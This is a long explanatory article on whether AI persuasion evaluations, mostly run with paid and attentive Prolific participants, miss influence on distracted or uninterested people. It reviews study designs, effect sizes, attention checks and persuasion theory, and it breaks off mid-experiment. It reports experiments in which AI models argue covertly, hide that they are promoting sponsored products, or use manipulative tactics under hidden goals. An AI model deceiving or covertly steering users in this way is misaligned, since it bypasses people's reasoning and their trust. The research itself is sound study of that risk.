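# Do AI persuasion evaluations miss people who are barely paying attention?

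## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think, feel or do by communicating with them. In AI persuasion, the persuader is a machine, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments, companies and universities run tests, called evaluations, to measure how persuasive these models are. They worry about elections, scams and propaganda, and about AI systems that might persuade the people who supervise them.

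The Oxford academic Felix Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the best evidence so far comes from studies in which participants are paid to talk with a chatbot and researchers check whether their opinions have changed. These participants give the chatbot some attention, but much of the time people give the messages around them very little. Someone who is distracted or uninterested might be easier to influence, by other means and without noticing, in which case the tests would understate the risk.

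*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with participants recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They earn about £12 an hour to rate their agreement with a UK policy, discuss it with a chatbot for a median of 14 minutes, and rate their agreement again. By contrast, someone cooking dinner who wants to know whether a sweetener is safe might type the question into Google, read a line or two of the AI-written summary at the top of the page, and go back to cooking. Nobody measures that person's opinion before or after.

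Summaries like the one he read are common. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it, and 58% of them made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. Fortune (2025) reported from Pew's data that only 8% of users who saw a summary clicked an ordinary search result, while users who saw none clicked nearly twice as often. Clicks don't measure how carefully anyone read, because a person who studied the summary and got a full answer would also leave without clicking.

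There is some evidence that such summaries can change minds. In an experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its stance in their attitudes, intentions and policy support than those who saw none. But unlike the man at the stove, they were looking at the page because they had joined a study.

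### Three claims in one

The suspicion that evaluations miss people like him contains three claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. Evaluations test mainly people who are paying attention.
2. A given message moves inattentive people more than attentive ones.
3. Evaluations therefore understate the risk from AI persuasion.

Whether evaluations test mainly attentive people depends on how researchers recruit participants and whom they exclude. Many use attention checks, survey items that catch participants who are not reading, and drop those who fail. Still, paying participants does not guarantee their full attention. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87% of the participants who saw a test hidden inside an AI's explanation failed it. The researchers mostly blamed the test, which they had hidden too well and attached to the easiest task, but they also thought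 many participants had probably solved tasks by only glancing at the material. Paid samples are therefore only loosely attentive and probably include some people who skim.

The claim that inattentive people move more in response to a given message is about psychology. It holds the message fixed, though anyone trying to influence a distracted audience might well write something different for them. There are reasons to expect either result. Someone who is half listening may resist less because they do less counterarguing (producing objections, silently or aloud), but they also take in less of the argument. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, in which the amount of thought people give a message determines which of its features change their attitudes, does not imply that people who think less will always change more.

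Suppose an evaluation tests mainly attentive people and finds an average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale. That result would understate the message's effect on inattentive people if they would have moved 15 points, and overstate it if they would have moved 2. The make-up of the sample is a reason to doubt that the 10-point figure applies to inattentive people, but we can't tell from it whether their shift would be larger or smaller.

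Risk depends not only on how much a message changes each person's views, but also on how many people receive it and how long the change lasts. A per-person score leaves out the last two. Showing that inattentive people are easier to persuade is therefore not enough to show that evaluations understate the risk. Evaluations could even overstate it if hardly any inattentive people ever receive the message. They could also understate the risk when inattentive people are harder to persuade, provided there are enough of them.

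### What "low attention" can mean

Low attention means spending little mental effort on a message. This can happen for several reasons, which don't necessarily occur together.

Some people pay little attention because they have a lasting lack of interest in the subject. Some voters, for example, do not follow politics and would not read carefully about trade policy even with free time and no distractions. Researchers cannot randomly assign this kind of inattention. They can only measure it and compare people with different levels of it, who also differ in other ways, such as how much they already know and how firm their opinions are.

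A person may also care a great deal but be distracted at that moment by a child or a television. Researchers can create distraction by giving half the participants a second task while the message plays, then comparing the two groups.

Incidental exposure means encountering a persuasive message while doing something else. People exposed this way may still be making an effort at what they are doing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had frequent e-book readers browse a real catalogue and choose a book to receive afterwards, in some conditions with the help of an AI that was promoting sponsored titles. The readers may have been concentrating hard on books but perhaps not thinking about whether the assistant favoured some titles over others. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026)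 gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their position on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A user who raises the topic may well be interested in it.

Kalla's chatbot is an example of stealth persuasion, in which an assistant argues for a position without revealing that it is doing so. Failing to notice this aim is different from failing to pay attention. Someone can read an answer carefully without suspecting that it was slanted. It is also possible to recognise an advertisement while barely paying attention to it, and still be slightly moved by it.

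### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon uses "persuasion" for changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for bypassing that process by deceiving them. Linch (2026) uses "persuasion" far more broadly, for shifting someone's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do something. This definition, from *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, explicitly includes deception.

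Influence on inattentive people doesn't fit neatly under either of Simon's two terms. If the summary about the sweetener opens with the possible harms and puts the reassuring evidence further down, every sentence in it could still be true, with all the reasons there for anyone who checks them. The man at the stove didn't check them, so any change in his view is hardly the reasoned kind Simon means, but nobody has lied to him either. "Influence" is a safer word for the whole range, with "manipulation" kept for deception, which arguably includes concealing an aim.

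The definition of persuasion affects which tests seem adequate. A debate with a chatbot is a sensible way to measure persuasion in Simon's sense, but it measures only a small part of what Linch's definition includes.

### How researchers measure a shift

The outcome may be an attitude, a belief or a behaviour. An attitude is a judgement for or against something ("the minimum wage should rise"), a belief is about what is true ("raising it causes job losses"), and a behaviour is something people do, such as signing a petition or giving money. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

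To isolate the effect of a message, researchers randomly assign each participant either to receive it or to join a control group that does not. This makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the message must have caused the difference. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so everyone had a conversation but only some encountered an argument. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who took part, but it does not make them representative of people who stayed away.

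If the control group ends with an average agreement of 50 on a 0 to 100 scale and the group that talked with the chatbot ends at 60, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). If individual answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, the same effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD, which researchers can compare with a result from a five-point scale. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

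"Percentage points" can also refer to the share of people who give an answer. If 45% of the control group supports a policy and 55% of the treated group does, that is also a 10 pp effect. It differs from a 10-point rise in an average score, which can happen without any opponent becoming a supporter. Hackenburg and colleagues also use the unit for money. Participants in one of their experiments could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and talking with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pp compared with the control group, or about 21 pence per person.

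Standard deviations (SD) can't be converted to percentage points (pp) at a fixed rate. In Kalla's experiment, one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 pp on a yes-or-no policy item, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted them by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 pp. The first effect is about 11 times as large as the second in SDs, but about 20 times as large in percentage points. The difference between these ratios is partly due to rounding. The rest can arise because the share of people who switch their answer depends on how many were close to undecided.

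### Capability and total influence

Most evaluations measure a model's capability, meaning how much it can persuade someone who is listening. Total influence is how much it persuades a whole population. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) explain the gap using two steps from the political scientist John Zaller: a voter must receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. They argue that research on AI has concentrated on acceptance and left out reception by relying on forced exposure, a design in which researchers assign participants to a message that they cannot easily skip.

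Roughly, then:

people changed ≈ people reached × share who take the message in × effect on those who do

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A campaign invites a million people to talk with a chatbot. One in a hundred accepts, and the conversation raises support among those 10,000 people by 10 percentage points, producing 1,000 new supporters. Meanwhile, a million people see a slanted search summary, 60% of them take in something from it, and support among those 600,000 rises by half a percentage point. That produces 3,000 new supporters, even though the effect per person is one-twentieth as large. But if the summary's effect were a tenth of a point, it would produce only 600 new supporters, fewer than the chatbot. Because the ranking can depend on such small differences, the effects need to be measured accurately, which takes very large samples.

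*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on digital content in general, argues for considering reach first. Content with high exposure often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Reach can be the obstacle for AI too. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to canvass by text message and reported that 1.7% of the targeted voters replied (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

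### Too low or too high

People who think the tests underestimate persuasion are concerned about influence that goes unnoticed. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues report that 17.9% of participants detected the promotion when the AI actively promoted sponsored titles, but only 9.5% did when it also concealed its intent. A shopper who detects nothing has little reason to argue back. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study that used 60 UK policy positions, provides some direct support for the idea that awareness protects people. Telling participants before the chat that the bot intended to persuade them reduced how far it moved them. If participants in ordinary evaluations guess what the chat is for, they may be more guarded than people using an assistant at home. But this evidence is about awareness, and it doesn't show what happens to people who know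 they are looking at an advert and are not much interested.

The opposite worry is that tests give the persuader attention that it would have to win in real life. Tadepalli points out that participants volunteer their attention for long conversations full of information, and calls this persuasion on easy mode. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a political video's effect in their survey experiment, where participants had to watch and were told to pay careful attention, would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was about 14%. But the answers ranged from 1% to 60% and were guesses about video adverts, so they are weak evidence of how much a chatbot's effect would shrink.

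Both worries could be justified in different cases. Tests might overstate how much a campaign's chatbot would sway voters who don't want to talk to it, and still miss how much a shopping assistant influences customers who suspect nothing. The two worries lead to conflicting predictions about an assistant that works a political argument into everyday use. Someone worried about unnoticed influence should expect it to move people at least as much as an open debate would, while someone worried about borrowed attention should expect it to move them less. Kalla compared the hidden and open approaches directly, using one chatbot and one economic policy, and found a smaller effect from the hidden one.

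## How AI persuasion is tested on paid participants

Most large tests of AI persuasion share a procedure. One example is the study by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared AI with expert humans. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion.

### One evaluation, step by step

Prolific members see the study and its pay in a listing and decide whether to take part. They must be at least 18 and fluent in English. They earn about £12 an hour, or about £2.80 for the median conversation of 14 minutes. In three of the four experiments, they can return for another session on a different issue.

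Paid participants first have to show that they are making an effort by completing a writing task, which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, marks as a pass or a fail. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 study of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in the journal *Science*, includes the wording of its version. Participants write a few sentences about one thing they would change about the world and why. GPT-4 marks only whether the answer makes sense, so wishing that everyone were poorer passes, as does hoping to eradicate malaria, but "i love dogs and cats" fails.

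Participants who pass then rate a UK policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers average the three ratings. Software randomly assigns each person on arrival to an AI instructed to persuade them, a human with the same task, or an AI that chats about something non-political. Nobody tells participants whether their partner is a human or an AI.

The conversation lasts two to ten turns, each made up of one message from the participant and one reply from the AI. Participants can stop after the second turn. The software ends the chat if either side is silent for four minutes, which can cut off a participant who steps away. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, so a typical conversation of six turns contained about 1,800 words of argument.

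Afterwards, participants rate the policy again. The researchers compare the second ratings of people who met a persuader with those of a control group who had the non-political chat, adjusting for everyone's first rating. The control group shows how often people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the argument, which subtracting each person's first rating from their second would not reveal.

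In the first two experiments, the AI raised agreement by 13.9 pp on this scale. Ordinary Prolific workers raised it by 4.7 pp, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament by 7.2 pp, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3 pp. After coaching with the same AI, the debaters reached 9.7 pp. In a third experiment, professional canvassers reached 6.9 pp. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. They attribute the lead mostly to the number of factual claims the AI could make without those limits.

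### How large the effects are, and compared with what

The 13.9 pp figure comes from some of the strongest models available at the time, given the instructions that had worked best in earlier research. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a wider range of models, from very small ones to the leading systems of early 2025, with eight persuasion strategies and 707 political issues. They count 76,977 participants, but many took part more than once, and only 42,357 were separate people. On average, conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 pp. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions reached 15.9 pp. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 pp.

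Some participants in that study read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message written by GPT-4o moved them 6.1 pp, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 pp further, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. This is the closest the study comes to a brief encounter with AI writing, like reading a search summary, but it isn't very close, because reading the message was the participants' task, whereas the man at the stove was trying to get back to his cooking.

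*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports smaller effects on voting intentions in the United States than in Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 US election, Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Those who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. The equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the standard version of the AI produced differences of 6.3 to 9.8 points, depending on the candidate.

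These figures are not directly comparable with the 9.4 pp, because they measure the share of people choosing a candidate rather than an average rating, and because both groups talked to an AI that was trying to persuade them. The gap between the groups therefore combines any shift towards Harris caused by one AI with any shift away from her caused by the other. The pro-Harris AI raised Harris's share by 2.1 pp, measured from before the conversation to after it.

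The largest effects came from asking people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to UK adults for about seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as signing only if they opened the petition's page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked the button. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 pp compared with a neutral chat in the first experiment, and by 19.7 pp in the second, which used strategies aimed at action.

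Yet support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD in the second experiment, and the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but the result for one strategy also suggests that the two effects are only weakly related. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion and the worst way to get a signature, though it still raised signing by 16.2 pp.

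Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Most evaluations measure opinions, so they would miss someone who already agreed and only needed prompting to act. That person might not need to read closely either, but the experiment didn't vary how closely people read.

Google DeepMind measures manipulation, which is narrower than persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. The paper reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About two-thirds of them talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another,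 they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive.

The comparison group in these experiments read cards with arguments slanted in the same direction. A null result would therefore mean only that the chatbot did no better than the cards, which may themselves have changed people's views a lot. The chatbot beat the cards on most measures for policy and investments. It did worse on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Explicit manipulative instructions raised the share of replies about public policy containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but often made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds.

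### Who gets into the data

All these effects describe people who joined a study, passed its checks and stayed until the end.

| Study | Who could take part | Screening | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against expert humans | Prolific members aged 18 or over, fluent in English | Writing task marked by GPT-4 | 3.5–5.0% after being matched with a partner |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | UK adults on Prolific, fluent in English | Writing task marked by GPT-4 | 1.7–3.5% after assignment |
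| Lin and colleagues, elections | People in the US, Canada and Poland | Separate analysis leaves out low-quality data | Canada: 164 of 1,694 who finished the opening questions. Poland: 262 of 2,380 who started |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | UK adults on Prolific, fluent in English | Bot check, and an attention check that 73 of 8,412 people failed in the first experiment and 66 of 10,317 in the second | 4.0% and 2.9% after assignment |
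| Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation | Crowd workers in the UK, US and India | Main text gives no exclusion figures | Main text gives no figures |

The attention checks, which exist to remove inattentive people, can hardly have mattered in the petition study. The 73 people who failed them in the first experiment were 0.9% of those assigned. If the researchers had kept them and the AI had no effect on any of them, the effect on signing would have fallen from 12.8 to about 12.7 percentage points. If the conversation had turned every one of them from a certain non-signer into a certain signer, the effect would have risen to only about 13.6 percentage points.

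Other studies exclude more participants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that 312 of the 2,361 people recruited for its first experiment through CloudResearch Connect, another website for paid studies, failed the attention and bot checks (13%). If the remaining participants moved 10 percentage points and the excluded ones would have moved 20, leaving them out would lower the average from 11.3 to 10. If the excluded ones would not have moved at all, leaving them out would raise it from 8.7 to 10. But some of the 312 may have been bots, which have no opinions to change.

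Checks also vary in strictness. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the study that told participants about the bot's aim, 56 people failed the writing task. The study had two further attention checks, but only the 53 people who failed both had to leave. Even the stricter screeners require only a minute or so of care at the beginning, so people can pass them and then skim the conversation.

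The people who never enrol are probably a bigger gap. Someone who finds politics tedious can choose a different study on Prolific, or not have an account at all. In the American election experiment, the median participant put their chance of voting at 100% before any conversation with an AI. People tend to overstate how likely they are to vote, but this still doesn't look like a sample full of people who ignore politics. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their participants to match the UK population by age, sex and education, and got much the same results. That is reassuring about those three characteristics, but reweighting can't correct for willingness to discuss public policy with a stranger for money, because everyone in the sample was willing.

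### What the payment buys

Participants are paid to join the conversation, and the procedure makes them think about the subject first. In the *Science* study, they rated the policy and explained in writing why they felt that way before the chat. Lin and colleagues had Americans choose the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in the election, write about why it mattered, and then compare the two candidates on it in writing. These participants had spent several minutes on the topic before the AI made its first argument.

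The manipulation experiments did more to keep participants' attention. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five turns of conversation, and people reading about public policy in the comparison group had to turn over all six cards. Participants in the policy experiments could not leave the browser window, because the researchers had invented some of the organisations and did not want anyone to look them up. The researchers say they let people in the health task choose between sleep, digestion and inflammation to keep them engaged.

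Pay doesn't account for all of the attention participants gave. In the *Science* study, they could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation ran to seven. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to mean that people enjoyed the conversations enough to continue. That may be right, though some may also have worried that a very short chat would look careless. Either way, participants had already set aside the time, and the researchers doubt that people will keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the attention they paid for as captive.

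This doesn't necessarily make the measured effects too large. Writing down their reasons might help participants remember them when the AI disagrees, which would make them harder to persuade. But it could also help the AI persuade them, since Lin and colleagues included people's written answers in the model's instructions. They also told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, which probably made people less suspicious than they would be of a campaign's chatbot. Because the procedure raises attention and lowers suspicion at once, we can't tell from the results how much each contributes to the measured effects.

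### What inattentive respondents do to a result

When inattentive people do get into a survey experiment, they usually make the measured effect smaller. Imagine that one participant in ten clicks through without reading the questions. Their answers will be the same on average whether they met a persuader or not, so they contribute an effect of zero:

measured effect = (0.9 × effect among careful respondents) + (0.1 × 0)

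If 10% of respondents click at random and the careful ones move 12 percentage points, the measured effect will be 10.8 points. Random clicking also adds noise, which makes the effect harder to detect.

Survey experiments outside AI research suggest that inattentive participants can make measured effects smaller. Peyton, Huber and Coppock repeated 12 older experiments on Americans in 2020, when online samples seemed to contain more inattentive people than before. The effects mostly went in the same direction as in the originals but were somewhat smaller, which the researchers thought was likely due to inattention.

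The zero in the calculation comes from people who ignored the questions, so it doesn't show that inattentive people are hard to persuade. If someone clicks at random, their answers don't reflect their opinion, even if the AI changed it. Someone else might half-read the AI's messages, pick up the general drift, and then answer the questions honestly. The AI's effect on them could be small or large, and it would appear correctly in the results. Attention checks are mostly designed to catch careless answering, but the suspicion about AI persuasion concerns people who read the messages carelessly, and they may still answer the questions carefully.

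Removing people who fail checks therefore improves the measurement for those who remain, but the results describe a narrower group. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances argued in 2014 that people who fail differ politically from those who pass, and advised researchers to report results at several levels of attention. That advice is hard to follow in the AI studies. When screening comes before the conversation, people who fail never talk to the AI, so there is no effect to report for them. In the first petition experiment, the 73 who failed had already been assigned to a group, but only about 15 of them would have been in the control group, far too few for a useful comparison.

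People who leave halfway may also distort the results, since some may leave because they are bored. In the first two experiments against human experts, fewer people dropped out when talking to an AI than to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the AI's lead under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and it remained above zero. In the *Science* study, counting everyone who left as not having changed their mind made no real difference to the main results, as one would expect when 5% or less of participants left.

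### Whether less interested people moved more

Participants in these studies still differ in knowledge and interest, so some may be persuaded more than others. The result that seems most relevant comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts. Of the 14 participant characteristics they examined, knowledge of the issue was one of only two that reliably changed the AI's advantage over humans. The advantage was 7.0 percentage points among less informed people and 5.4 points among better informed ones.

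But this is the difference between the AI's effect and the humans' effect, so it doesn't measure how far the AI moved anyone. Suppose the AI moves less informed people by 12 pp and humans move them by 5 pp, while the AI moves better informed people by 14 pp and humans move them by 8.6 pp. The AI's advantage would be 7.0 and 5.4 pp, as reported, even though the AI moved the less informed group less. The same two numbers would also fit if the AI had moved the less informed group more. To learn whether less informed people are easier for AI to persuade, we need to compare each group with its own control group.

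The election study's turnout results are more relevant. Among Harris supporters who were not already certain to vote, those who talked with the pro-Harris AI ended up 5.2 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale of voting likelihood than those who talked with the pro-Trump AI. Among Harris supporters who were already at 100, the difference was 0.5 points. The corresponding differences for Trump supporters were 4.0 and 0.8 points. Less committed voters therefore moved more. The obvious explanation, which Lin and colleagues give, is that people at 100 can't go any higher. They also made this split after seeing the data, which is a reason for some caution.

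People who know less may be easier to inform, because more of what they read is new to them. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on election campaigns in which voters moved more when they received information about candidates they knew less about. But this effect depends on people reading the information, and none of the comparisons between participants covers uninformed people who scroll past 1,800 words instead of being paid to read them. The comparisons suggest that lack of knowledge may increase the effect of a message people take in, but they don't show what happens when people hardly take it in.

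### The decisions that rest on these tests

AI companies use experiments like these when they judge whether a model is safe to release. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether articles and chatbots from GPT-4o changed participants' political opinions more than articles by professional writers did. The AI was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons but not overall. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's risks, this put text just inside the company's "medium" category for persuasion, while voice was rated low risk. OpenAI's rules at the time barred it from releasing a model that still rated "high" after safety measures, so a result from paid participants could in principle have stopped a launch.

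In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.0, published in September 2025. Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind the manipulation results that the company published for Gemini 3 Pro. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Neither company's framework nor the EU code requires tests on people who are distracted or uninterested.

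The EU's AI Act is more relevant because it bans some AI practices that use "subliminal techniques", meaning influence below the level of awareness. The ban applies only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Subliminal influence is different from low attention, but neither is likely to occur in a chatbot conversation of at least five turns. Akbulut and colleagues list subliminal techniques among the things they have not yet tested.

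## What theories of persuasion predict when attention is low

Tests of AI persuasion include few people who barely take in the message. Psychologists had theories about such people long before chatbots existed, because television advertisers and political campaigns have always had inattentive audiences. These theories differ on how easily such audiences are influenced, and in most of them it depends on the message.

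### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced contradictory results. Expert speakers, for example, were more persuasive than non-experts in some studies, equally persuasive in others, and less persuasive in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, try to resolve these contradictions by looking at how much people think about a message. They argue that people want their opinions to be correct but don't have time to examine every message. A feature that persuades someone who is thinking hard may therefore have no effect on someone who isn't, and vice versa.

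They call this thinking elaboration, which means relating a message's arguments to what you already know, not just concentrating. They imagine people hearing the US Treasury secretary propose a tax reform. One person goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and recalculates his taxes under the new system. Others support the plan because they trust the secretary, or reject it because they oppose any tax increase.

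People elaborate only if they have both the motivation and the ability. Motivation is higher when the subject affects them personally or when they enjoy thinking. Ability is lower when they are distracted, know little about the subject or can't follow the message. A voter with no interest in trade policy lacks motivation. The man at the stove wants to know about the sweetener but lacks the ability while he is cooking. After dinner he may go back and think about what he read, but the voter probably won't unless something makes trade policy matter to her.

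When elaboration is high, people follow what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and whether they change their minds depends on the quality of the arguments. When it is low, they follow the peripheral route, and any change comes from peripheral cues, such as the source's expertise or the number of points made. A cue may support a quick inference ("she's an expert, so she's probably right") or attach a good or bad feeling to the idea. When motivation and ability are both very low, Petty and Cacioppo think a strong feeling could even change someone's attitude without their noticing.

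The same feature can be a cue for one person and an argument for another. Petty and Cacioppo's example is a cigarette advertisement that lists 20 reasons to choose the brand. A smoker over 50 may read the reasons closely to learn about tar, while a teenager who doesn't smoke may just notice that there are a lot of them. Similarly, a chatbot reply packed with factual claims could persuade careful readers through the content of the claims, and skimmers simply because there are so many.

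A feature can also affect how much people think. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes an experiment in which a socially attractive source made people examine the arguments more carefully. This increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. A prestigious name can therefore reduce agreement if it gets people to read a weak argument more carefully.

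### What follows for inattentive people

In this theory, an argument is strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who examine it. It doesn't have to be true, and Petty and Cacioppo mention that experimenters may have to make up information to write strong arguments. A chatbot's false claim can therefore be a strong argument if readers find it convincing.

| | High elaboration | Low elaboration |
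|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | Large shift towards the message | Smaller shift from the arguments, with cues mattering more |
| Weak arguments | Little shift, or a shift away from the message | Less resistance to the arguments, with cues mattering more |

Distraction should therefore help weak arguments, because people miss their flaws, and hurt strong ones, because people miss their merits. Kruglanski and Thompson, critics of the theory, report that Petty, Wells and Brock found this pattern in a 1976 experiment.

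A strong enough cue, such as a trusted source, can make distracted readers easier to persuade than careful ones, even when the message is strong. Suppose a strong message moves careful readers 12 points towards its position and a weak one moves them 4 points away. Distraction halves both effects, to 6 points towards and 2 away. Suppose also that a trusted source adds 3 points for distracted readers and nothing for careful ones. Distracted readers then move 9 points towards the strong message's position, compared with 12 for careful readers, and 1 point towards the weak message's position, while careful readers move 4 points away. If the source added 7 points instead of 3, distracted readers would move further towards the position of both messages than careful readers would.

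The model therefore allows influence to be greatest when attention is low, but doesn't imply that it will be. Petty and Cacioppo claim only that cues become *relatively* more important as elaboration falls. When motivation is low, they write, cues will be responsible "if any influence occurs at all". A cue could therefore account for all of a distracted person's shift even if the shift is tiny.

The arguments in AI evaluations are probably strong in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, since they change people's views a lot in studies that encourage careful reading. If so, distraction should usually reduce their effect, and an evaluation with attentive participants would overstate their effect on distracted people. The model gives more reason to worry about poor arguments that come with a trusted name or a confident tone, because attentive participants might reject them while distracted people accept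 them.

Petty and Cacioppo also expect attitudes formed with little thought to fade sooner, to give way more easily to opposing arguments and to predict behaviour less well. People who think through an argument repeatedly draw on what they know about the subject, which ties the new attitude to their other beliefs, while people who rely on a cue may do this only once. The prediction applies even when attitudes change by the same amount, so a 5-point shift from a cue would be less useful to a persuader than a 5-point shift from arguments.

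Persuaders can partly make up for this with repetition. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that constant reminders, such as political posters, may be enough to get people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. People who do so may then take more interest in the subject and think about it carefully, which could make the attitude last. Even a shift that fades within a week can matter if it happens the day before an election.

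Low effort also doesn't always lead people to rely on cues, as the model's simplest version suggests it should. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) describes research by Arceneaux and Vander Wielen in which people who made little effort followed their party's position on who should control environmental policy, while those who thought harder followed the arguments. But on government health care, a more prominent issue, the low-effort people relied on the arguments too. People may take in an argument without much effort if they have heard about the issue often enough.

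### Using cues and arguments together

Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model, at about the same time. Systematic processing means examining all the relevant information. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken (1980) found that people with more at stake relied on a message's content, while those with less at stake relied on simple rules. She also found that opinion changes due to content lasted longer.

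Both models allow people to use cues and arguments together. But in the ELM, cues have less effect as people think more about the arguments, while in Chaiken's model the two can vary independently. A simple rule, such as trusting experts, may add to the effect of the arguments. It may also change how people read them, so that the same sentence seems more convincing from an expert. Or the arguments may contradict the rule and cancel its effect, as most experiments have found when people were willing and able to examine the content.

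In Chaiken's model, people with more at stake can rely more on simple rules, because they look harder for anything that will help them decide. A cue can therefore sway attentive people too. Someone making an urgent medical decision may study an AI's answer carefully and still read it more favourably because it comes from a company they trust.

People must also have learned a rule, think of it at the time and believe it is reliable before it can influence them. A search engine's logo should make the man at the stove more likely to accept the summary if he believes that search engines are usually right. Otherwise, the logo should have little effect, however distracted he is.

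### Are cues really different from arguments?

Kruglanski and Thompson object to dividing persuasion into two kinds. They argue that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people use both in the same way. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, wants to ban the refrigerant freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener reasons that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and freon damages it, so freon should be banned. Another reasons that experts are right, and Dr Smith is an expert, so freon should be banned. Both listeners combine a general belief with a particular fact to reach their conclusion.

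According to Kruglanski and Thompson, cues appeared to work differently from arguments in earlier experiments because they were easier to process. In all 13 prominent studies they examined, they judged the cue easier to process than the arguments, and the cue never came after the arguments. A distracted person might therefore pick up the cue because it was brief and came early.

To test this, they made the cue long. Students read a one-page CV of a man who supported compulsory final exams at their university, then a letter with his arguments. The CV showed him to be either an expert on university teaching or a specialist in physical education for schoolchildren. Half the students had to remember a nine-digit number while reading.

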